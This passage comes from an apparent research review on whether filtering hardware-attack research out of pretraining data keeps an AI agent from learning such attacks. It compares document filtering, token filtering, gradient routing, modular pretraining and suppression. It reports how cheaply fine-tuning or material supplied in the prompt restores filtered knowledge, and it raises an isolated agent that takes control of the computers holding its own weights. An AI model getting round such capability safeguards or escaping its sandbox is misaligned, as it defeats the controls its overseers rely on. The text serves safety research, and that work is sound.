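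None of these results shows what a filtered model could do, because all of the models had probably read a great deal about hardware attacks. A fair test would be to train a model on text from before 2014, give it a susceptible machine and see whether it discovered rowhammer. Talkie, with its 1931 cutoff, shows that such training is roughly feasible, but nobody appears to have tried the test for hardware attacks.

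Without such a test, premise 2 looks strongest for exploitation content. Specialists developed the methods that defeat a particular card's undocumented defences, and a model is unlikely to reconstruct them from a textbook. Susceptibility content is harder to keep from an agent than from a model that can't run code, because an agent can measure the machine it has access to. The premise is mostly false for existence content, because a capable model can derive much of it from the physics and engineering its developer wants it to know.

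## What happens when whole documents are removed

Premise 3 holds only if removing the texts removes the capability and the capability stays gone when somebody tries to restore it. Nobody seems to have tested this for hardware attacks. The evidence comes mainly from biology, where a few teams have trained models from scratch with and without certain data. AI companies have the money for larger experiments but disclose little about their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI has, however, disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model, one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download.

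### Building the filter

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had collected as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The papers cover subjects such as virology methods, which a weapon maker would need but which are fairly harmless on their own. The researchers then went through five steps:

1. They used a language model to extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers and to discard terms unrelated to biological risk. They kept a term only if the suspect papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in a set of labelled biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, ranging from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics".
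2. They searched about 410 million web documents for these terms. Some 35 million documents, or 8.4 percent, contained at least two of them.
3. They trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a flagged document was to belong to the forget domain.
4. They set the threshold for removal at 0.0105, so a document had to go if its estimated probability was above about 1 percent. This was very cautious. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2 percent of the documents in the last part of the corpus instead of 5 percent.
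5. They trained new models from scratch on what was left. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion were richer in science. The filtered corpora were smaller, so those models went through some of the text twice.

The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents in the training data, but a developer can leave it out. The researchers' "strong" filter had no classifier and removed every document with two listed terms. Their "weak" filter treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed 5 percent of the documents instead of 9 percent.

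Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation for a training run, even with the classifier running on the whole corpus, but it was crude. In one test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98 percent of the suspect ones, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were suspect. The weak filter removed an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

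### What the filtered models knew

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the subject that the filtering was meant to remove. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. The other scored each option separately, so that a model couldn't compare them.

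| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biothreat questions, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

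With the answer options shown, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above, so half of the measured knowledge remained. When the answers were scored separately, the unfiltered model was 11.3 points above chance, the weakly filtered model was 1.8 points above, and the strongly filtered model did no better than chance. Some of the weakly filtered model's 9 points may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

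The general scores barely changed, except for a 1.7-point loss on MMLU under the strong filter and a 7-point gain on LAMBADA under the weak filter. The LAMBADA gain probably isn't a benefit of filtering. The unfiltered model gained almost 10 points on the same test after a little extra training on exam questions, so the score seems to depend heavily on details of training.

Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, which is correct if one counts only the score above chance:

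(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 0.33

Removing whole documents left two-thirds of a small amount of knowledge intact. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not drop significantly, but the mathematics results were noisy.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can look accurate and still make a poor filter. Of the six methods they tried, the most accurate on labelled documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's large models, with a written description of what to flag. Running it on the whole corpus was too expensive, so they used a smaller classifier and tried the large model as a second check. With that check, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful questions instead of lowering it. The labelled documents, which language models had written, may not have resembled real training text closely enough. A developer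 filtering out hardware attacks could also choose a classifier that does well on labelled documents but filters poorly, and would have to train a model to find out.

### Fine-tuning a filtered model

To test whether fine-tuning could restore the filtered knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the biothreat papers they had used to build the filter. The longest attack went through the papers twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the model's parameters after a small batch of text. The filtered models improved, but they still had noticeably less biothreat knowledge at the end than the unfiltered model.

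Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred training steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. In the same experiments, this protection disappeared early in the attack. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles removed it, whereas the filtered models learned nothing about biothreats from those articles. Circuit breaking probably failed because, like refusal training, it leaves the knowledge in the model.

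The researchers tried to make the models' ignorance last longer by having a language model rewrite the biothreat papers with false facts and adding the results to the training data. The attempt failed, slightly slowing relearning on one kind of test but often increasing the models' scores on the others. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

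Filtering also does little against some kinds of harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, which were trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found that fine-tuning made them comply with harmful requests almost as easily as an unfiltered model. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, filtering should work better for content on how to exploit a flaw than for content saying that the flaw exists.

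### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biothreat papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking could block this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the summary.

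O'Brien and colleagues see less danger where the information is easy to find, since a person who can give a paper to the model can also read it. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because an agent can both explain a method and carry it out.

An isolated agent may have nobody to give it papers, but it may find a security notice, detailed driver documentation or a copy of a paper on the computer it is using, and anything it reads can become part of its prompt. A developer who filtered the training data would therefore also have to check what was on the machine.

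This weakness is useful when the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let only trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers. A memory designer could then get help with rowhammer from a model that had never trained on the subject.

### Protein models as a test case

Protein and genome models come closest to a science-only model, and at least two were trained on filtered data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins. Researchers later improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning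 it on the missing genomes. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability they had recovered.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by guessing amino acids that the training program has hidden. The full corpus had about 49.5 million proteins, and the researchers built four filters of increasing breadth:

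| Filter | What it removed | Proteins removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The tiers are nested, so each filter removes everything that the narrower ones do. Tier 0 is meant to stop a model from learning about a viral protein from a similar one in, say, a bacterium. The hardware equivalent would be to remove the most closely related chapters of ordinary engineering books along with the papers on attacks. Two still narrower groups, dangerous pathogens on government control lists and influenza A, were used only for testing.

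The researchers measured each model's error in nats, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid. The next table shows how much the broadest filter, tier 0, increased the error on viral proteins, and what it cost to bring the error back to the unfiltered model's level. The costs are for the group of viral proteins whose error took the most computing to bring back, at the researchers' price of $4 an hour for a data-centre GPU.

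| Parameters | Increase in error on viral proteins | Cost of restoring performance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 nats | Less than $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 nats | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 nats | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 nats | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 nats | $47 to $79 |

An increase of 0.26 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct answer by e^−0.26, or 0.77. A model that would have given the correct amino acid a 40 percent probability would give it about 31 percent. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.006 nats at any size.

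Filtering did more damage to larger models because large unfiltered models are much better at viral proteins than small ones, and a filtered model misses most of that improvement. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and their score was the correlation between those rankings and laboratory measurements, with 1 being perfect. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter but by only 0.071 with tier 1. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Rathi and Radford, who filter single tokens instead of whole documents, likewise found that filtering a language model's data becomes more effective as training grows.

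A narrow filter achieved most of the effect. In the models with 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 but increased the error only 1.6 times as much. The increase was very uneven across viruses. In the largest model with tier 1, about 77 percent of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and that the unfiltered model predicted best. In the 650-million-parameter model, the error for influenza A hardly changed. A filter can only take away what a model would otherwise have learned, so removing rowhammer papers would achieve little if the model would have learned little from them.

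Filtering one group of viruses did little harm to predictions about the others. This is encouraging for premise 3, because it means the models needed data on a family to predict it well, and data on related families didn't readily make up for the gap.

### Resistant but cheap to undo

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins to restore the lost ability. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on one GPU. This was less than half a percent of the computation used to train it originally, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. The error on other proteins rose only slightly. The filter had done the most damage on proteins of human-infecting viruses. For most of these viruses, the 650-million-parameter model's error was back to normal at the first check, after about $2 of computing.

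Some of the ability also returned without any viral data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measured mutations in non-viral proteins, it closed 63 percent of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33 percent. An unfiltered model improved from the same training and stayed ahead. A science-only model might likewise regain some of the skill that attacks require, because its developer would train it on engineering tasks such as measuring circuits.

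These results are consistent with the claim that filtering resists tampering, because that claim compares filtering with other safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks would cost about $50. At that rate, the few hundred steps that defeat an ordinary safeguard would cost a dollar or two. Filtering is therefore dozens of times more resistant, but still cheap to attack. Maiwald and colleagues treat $50 as the price of reversing the filter, but the filtered language models had only partly recovered after 10,000 steps, and nobody has measured what a full recovery would cost.

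The cost of restoring a model rises with its size and could become an obstacle for much larger models. If it grew tenfold with every fivefold increase in parameters, roughly as in the table, restoring a model with 75 billion parameters would cost between $5,000 and $8,000. That would deter a curious amateur but not a criminal group or a government. The cost estimate is very rough because it assumes that a trend in small protein models would continue in much larger ones.

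O'Brien and colleagues expect training data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The dataset of biothreat papers and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But most data on viral proteins is public, and so is most research on hardware attacks. An attacker would still have to collect and prepare the papers, but wouldn't need to hire experts to discover what they contain.

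All of these attacks require access to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes the model for its customers. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no such service, users can't retrain the model. An isolated agent can't retrain itself either, unless it gains control of the computers that store its weights. The ease of restoring filtered knowledge is therefore a serious objection to filtering for an open-weight model, but a much weaker one for a science-only model in a closed sandbox. The developer would still have to prevent theft, because a thief could restore the missing knowledge just as easily.

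### From biology to hardware

None of these studies removed texts on hardware security. O'Brien and colleagues used documents on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep when they trained their classifier. Their results show that filtering can suppress one technical subject in a language model, but that subject was fairly easy to recognise by its vocabulary. Research on hardware attacks shares much more of its language with the engineering that a developer wants to keep, a problem discussed under premise 4.

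The experiments also measured something easier to suppress than the ability to carry out an attack. A language model that can't answer a multiple-choice question about viruses has probably not learned the answer, but an agent can learn about a chip by measuring it, even if it has never read about it. Maiwald and colleagues similarly note that they measured how well a model predicts viral proteins, not how much harm it could do.

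The effect of filtering on larger models is harder to judge. The largest language model in these experiments whose size is public had 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers stopped training it well short of the best models of that size. Filtering had more effect in larger protein models, which suggests that it would work better still in a large science-only model. But protein models only predict amino acids, whereas a large model trained on engineering might infer part of the missing material.

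## Removing passages, or confining knowledge to removable parts of a model

A textbook chapter on memory design might have thirty pages on cells, refresh and error correction, and one page on rowhammer attacks. A filter that works on whole documents can't remove that page without removing the rest. O'Brien and colleagues' word list would flag the whole chapter if that page contained just two suspect terms.

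Models learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted French. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. A document filter would therefore remove about one non-medical token for every medical one, and still leave medical passages in many of the documents it kept.

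Researchers have tried three finer methods: removing only the offending passages, confining what the model learns about a subject to weights that can later be deleted, and both removing the documents and training the model against them.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering by token requires a label for every token, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They had other language models describe each feature and sort the descriptions, which left 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these strongly. Neighbouring tokens then also counted if they activated even one, so that the label covered all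 of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running this tool on the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so the researchers used about 8 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It is built on two small language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of a token.

They tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. Suppose the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went home."

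- With loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but training skips the adjustments that would teach it to predict the three marked words.
- With removal, a placeholder replaces the marked words, so the model never sees them.

Loss masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about the marked words, because they help it predict "and went home". Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

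Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Both kinds of filtering worked best on the largest models, where the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. After 7,000 hours of training, a token-filtered model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained for one hour, and a document-filtered model would match an unfiltered one trained for about 230 hours.

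The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. When training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model took only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in that range, so the estimate seems to depend on extrapolating the trend below it.

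Other tests support this result. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Those with token filtering did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and no worse on other sciences. When the models answered health questions in their own words, another language model marked the token-filtered models correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

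The effect also lasted longer under fine-tuning than that of RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a safeguard that, like circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the forget domain. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a model's medical performance took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

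Rathi and Radford found that token removal made a model easier to train to refuse questions about the removed subject, though not knowing a subject might be expected to make this harder. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering probably helps because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

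But that ability is coarse. Small token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A science-only model with the same weakness might learn to refuse questions about hardware attacks in general but not to treat rowhammer and air-gap channels differently.

Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more tokens, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Filtering also has to start early. Starting 40 percent of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective.

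### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Localisation methods let the model read everything but control which of its weights learn from which text. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these adjustments. The developer adds spare weights to the model and directs what the model learns about the unwanted subject into them. Deleting the spare weights after training should then remove that knowledge.

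This method is appealing because it can work when many labels are missing. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single internal dimension. Words they had not labelled, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same dimension. The researchers call this effect absorption.

With absorption, training on labelled rowhammer papers could make the spare weights good at predicting text about the subject. When the model later trains on an unlabelled rowhammer paper, the spare weights would be active and would already predict much of it correctly. Few errors would remain to correct, so the rest of the model would change little. With a document filter, by contrast, the model learns from every paper the filter misses.

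Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version that treats each text according to its label:

- On texts labelled as forget domain, only the reserved weights change.
- On texts confidently labelled as retain domain, the training program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled texts, all the weights take part and all of them can change.

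They tested it by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that had learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. The reserved weights made up about 3 percent of each layer. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens:

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.0067

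Less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish leaked through, whereas a filter that missed the same text would let all of it through. Leakage also fell as the researchers enlarged the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by comparing how much unlabelled Spanish and English text changed the model's weights. Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than English did, which is consistent with absorption. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

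Their second experiment is closer to the hardware problem because the subject to be removed was closely related to others. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology by localisation. They compared this with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All three methods left the model as weak at biology as if it had lost at least 95 percent of its training. In the neighbouring subjects, the equivalent loss was 7 percent for the narrow filter, 38 percent for localisation and 67 percent for the broad filter. On general knowledge, the loss from localisation was about 5 percent, while the filters improved performance because the freed computing was used to train on other articles.

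A loss equivalent to 38 percent of training would be serious if the neighbouring subject were electronics. However, localisation removed slightly more biology than either filter, so the narrow filter isn't better in every respect. Localisation was also about as durable as filtering under fine-tuning. The model took 350 steps to recover after either localisation or the broad filter, 325 after the narrow filter and 50 after RMU.

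### A module for cybersecurity

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a small module for each sensitive subject beside the main network. Each module always learns from texts on its subject, while the main network learns from them only part of the time. In a test on children's stories, letting the main network learn from all the texts on sensitive subjects made it better at everything, including the subjects it was meant to lack. Letting it learn from none of them made it worse at everything, so a developer has to choose a compromise.

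One of their four modules covered cybersecurity, which is the closest published test to hardware attacks. It was trained on about 40 million tokens of arXiv papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. These papers probably included some research on side channels, since much of it appears under security. The other modules covered virology, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

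The researchers trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With complete labels, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering whole documents, and both methods removed more knowledge as the models grew. When half the labels were missing, deleting modules worked better in a 400-million-parameter model. After deletion, that model predicted text in the four domains targeted for removal as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for filtering.

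Sixty percent of the ability remaining is far more than the one seven-thousandth in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Much of the difference probably comes from the measurements. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical tokens from their medical test text, whereas Roland and colleagues scored whole papers, which consist largely of ordinary English. The models also differed in size.

In an analysis of single sentences, deleting the cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting specialist words such as "attack" and "misclassify", but hardly worse at predicting ordinary ones. In a rowhammer paper, the specialist words would include "row", "refresh" and "activation", which memory designers use every day. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if a forget domain overlaps too much with what the model should know, there may be no method that separates them cleanly. Their experiment can't show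 how serious this would be for hardware, because they didn't report results for electronics separately.

Researchers have since applied gradient routing to larger models, but only after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports tests on existing pretrained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models' original weights stayed fixed, so they would have kept anything they had learned about hardware attacks in pretraining.

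### Training a model against a subject

Filtering withholds texts but doesn't stop a model from learning the subject in other ways. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical documents from a web corpus, amounting to 20 percent of its tokens. They then pretrained on the rest, and after every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the actual next token less probable. The extra steps add about 2 percent to the computation, and the ordinary training between them repairs much of the damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

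They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
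| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The advantage of suppression over document filtering alone grew with every increase in model size. At the largest size, suppression multiplied the number of tokens by more than 20 compared with filtering alone. Gradient ascent also gave a better balance than the six more elaborate objectives the researchers tried in its place.

The fine-tuning still takes very little compute in absolute terms. Fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 13 million billion operations, which one data-centre GPU can do in about a minute. Preparing the papers and finding good settings would take an attacker longer. The result is also weaker on medical questions than on medical papers. When the researchers fine-tuned the two largest models for longer, the suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than models trained with document filtering,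 but by the end they were no worse than models trained with token filtering.

Token filtering looks weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's work than in Rathi and Radford's. Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing it took about twice as many tokens as undoing document filtering at 1.03 billion parameters, while Rathi and Radford's results imply a ratio of almost nine at 1.8 billion. The larger model may explain some of this gap. The document filters also differed. Glarou and Jaggi used a very cautious one that caught 99 percent of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

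Suppression harmed biology more than document filtering did. In the largest model, it increased error on the correct answers to biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token filtering. The researchers chose the token filter's settings to match general performance, and in this model it hid 20 percent of all tokens. A lighter token filter would probably have done less damage.

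The results also depend on the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into adjustments and keeps running averages of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the models became much worse at biology and looked much worse at medicine, but most of the extra damage in medicine disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning. A high error on the forget domain is therefore poor evidence of lasting removal unless it persists after someone tries to restore the knowledge.

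### How the methods compare

The table uses the experiments closest to pretraining a model without a given subject.

| Method | What is removed | Tolerance of labelling errors | Harm to nearby subjects | Largest model pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level filtering | Marked passages, before the model learns from them | Low, though removing more text helps | Slight loss in biology, but more under heavy filtering | 1.8 billion parameters |
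| Knowledge localisation | Reserved weights, after training | High when labels are missing | Equivalent to losing 38 percent of training in subjects close to biology | 5 billion parameters |
| Suppression during pretraining | Whole documents, some of which the model also trains against | Not tested, and wrong labels can do extra harm | More harm to biology than document filtering alone | 1.03 billion parameters |

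Token-level filtering looks best suited to the textbook chapter with one page on attacks, if a classifier can find the page. Localisation looks better if the classifier will miss many texts. Suppression mainly guards against fine-tuning, so it matters most for weights that a developer publishes or a thief might steal. Developers can combine it with token filtering, although Glarou and Jaggi haven't yet tested the combination.

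### What a trial on hardware texts would need

Token filtering mainly needs labels. Rathi and Radford's tool yielded 600 medical features, but it may have very few for rowhammer or fault injection. They expect this problem in more specialised domains. As an alternative, they had a language model label whole sentences or documents and gave every token that label, and the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. Experts in hardware security would still have to write the labelling rules, including one for measurements that both designers and attackers need.

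A trial of localisation could start from Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module. The researchers would narrow its subject to the four bodies of hardware research and return networking, operating systems and the rest of security to the main network. Data might be scarce. If a paper has about 10,000 tokens, the original module learned from roughly 4,000 papers, and a module for rowhammer alone would have far fewer. The trial should also reproduce the labelling gaps a real classifier would leave. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels regardless of subject, but a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of paper repeatedly, such as one on air-gap channels that is mostly about cooling fans. The "California" result suggests that absorption can cope with some gaps of this kind. The developer would also have to destroy or guard every copy of the complete model, because each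 copy contains the module's knowledge until someone deletes it.

Suppression would need the purest set of examples. In Glarou and Jaggi's set, 94 percent of the documents were medical, but the model still got worse at biology. *GDDRHammer* would count as a hardware attack paper under any sensible rule, but gradient ascent on the whole text would also train the model against the paper's explanation of how DRAM works. Restricting suppression to marked tokens would reduce this damage. In the medical experiments, this restriction did less harm to biology but made the missing knowledge easier to restore. Attack code and step-by-step exploitation passages would be the safest material to suppress first.

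A trial of any of these methods would need an unfiltered model that is good enough at hardware attacks for researchers to measure a loss of that ability. Rathi and Radford found that models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for their medical exam questions, and hardware attacks are a rarer subject than medicine. The trial would also need separate scores for memory design, circuit timing and signal integrity, since an average over all of engineering could hide a large loss in one of them. Researchers would also have to test the finished model's attacks on a vulnerable machine, as well as its answers to questions.

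## Whether the texts can be separated from electronics and computer engineering

To filter the data, someone has to label which texts count as research on hardware attacks. Premise 4, that removing these texts leaves the model's engineering competence largely intact, depends on how much ordinary engineering those labels cover. In the medical experiments, token filtering made the models only slightly worse at biology. But engineers who design memory chips have to know how those chips fail, while biologists can work without knowing how doctors treat heart failure.

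### The same physics in different fields

Engineers who work on memory reliability study the same loss of charge that causes rowhammer. *ColumnDisturb* (2025), a paper about disturbance along a chip's columns, explains rowhammer alongside retention failures, in which a cell loses its charge before the next refresh. Some cells hold their charge for many hours and others for only milliseconds, so designers have to set the refresh interval for the weakest cells. Kim and colleagues found in 2014 that the cells rowhammer flips are mostly not those that lose charge fastest, but designers who want to prevent it likewise have to plan for the most easily disturbed cells.

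The computer industry also pays for this research. *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* (2025) acknowledges support from Google, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and VMware for the team's work on disturbance errors since 2011, three years before the paper that made rowhammer public.

A much smaller part of the rowhammer literature is useful only for attacks, and nearly all of that part is about exploitation. Some cases are unclear even here. For example, manufacturers don't say which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, so attackers and researchers who test memory for reliability both have to work this out.

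Fault injection overlaps even more with ordinary engineering. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024) describes it as a way to test circuits by deliberately introducing faults and observing the response. The methods it lists include electrical, optical, thermal, magnetic and radiation techniques, and *CHERI under Fault Injection* gives a similar list of attack methods. According to *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023), two major safety standards recommend fault injection: IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles. The purpose is to show that a malfunction won't make the system dangerous. *RESCUE* (2019) reports that one such fault injection campaign typically takes hundreds of thousands of simulations of a chip's logic gates.

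The two literatures also cite each other. *SoK* (2025), a beginner's introduction to fault attacks, cites papers on memory errors caused by protons and neutrons, and one on radiation-proof circuits for Galileo, NASA's mission to Jupiter. A filter that followed citations from attack papers would soon reach papers on spacecraft engineering.

An attacker differs from a cosmic ray in being able to choose when and where the fault happens. Suppose three computers vote on every result, and each has a one-in-a-million chance, q, of being wrong at a given step. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about

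3q² = 3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

An attacker who disturbs a power supply that all three share can make them fail together, and then the calculation no longer applies. Safety engineers also study shared causes of failure, so a model could learn this without reading about attacks. From their work alone, it would be less likely to learn how to choose the moment when a wrong value does the most damage, or how to get past tamper sensors.

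Side channels and air-gap channels rely on the same physics as electromagnetic compatibility (keeping devices from disturbing one another) and signal integrity (getting a signal along a wire undistorted). Students of both fields learn that changing currents radiate and that neighbouring wires pick up each other's signals. Courses on power measurement teach how to find a small variation in current among larger ones.

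Engineers in these fields usually check whether a device's total emissions exceed a limit, whereas an attacker checks whether the emissions vary with a secret, so a device can pass the emissions test and still leak the secret. The differences in current that Kocher and colleagues measured on smart cards were too small to exceed any emissions limit.

The statistics for finding such a leak are fairly standard. One question in a test of language models by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CESBench*, concerns the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variance that depends on the data divided by the variance that doesn't. The share of the total variance that depends on the data is

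share = SNR ÷ (1 + SNR)

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25, the signal's share of the total variance is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or one fifth. Statisticians use the same quantity to judge how well a regression fits. Removing the side-channel papers would therefore hide an application of this mathematics more than the mathematics itself. The parts specific to attacks are the models that link a particular cipher's internal values to power use and the software that makes a cable or a fan transmit data.

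Research on GPU memory leakage is probably the easiest of the four bodies of work to separate. A programmer who writes graphics drivers needs to know that memory keeps its contents and that the driver should clear it between users. Both facts can be taught without describing how somebody reconstructed another user's chat.

### Six documents

The table illustrates the difficulty by comparing how two reasonable labellers would treat particular documents. Both keep existence content and remove exploitation content. The cautious one also removes susceptibility content, and the permissive one keeps it.

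| Document | What it contains | Cautious labeller | Permissive labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory datasheet | Refresh interval, timings and commands | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Textbook chapter on crosstalk | Why a signal on one wire disturbs the next | Keeps it | Keeps it |
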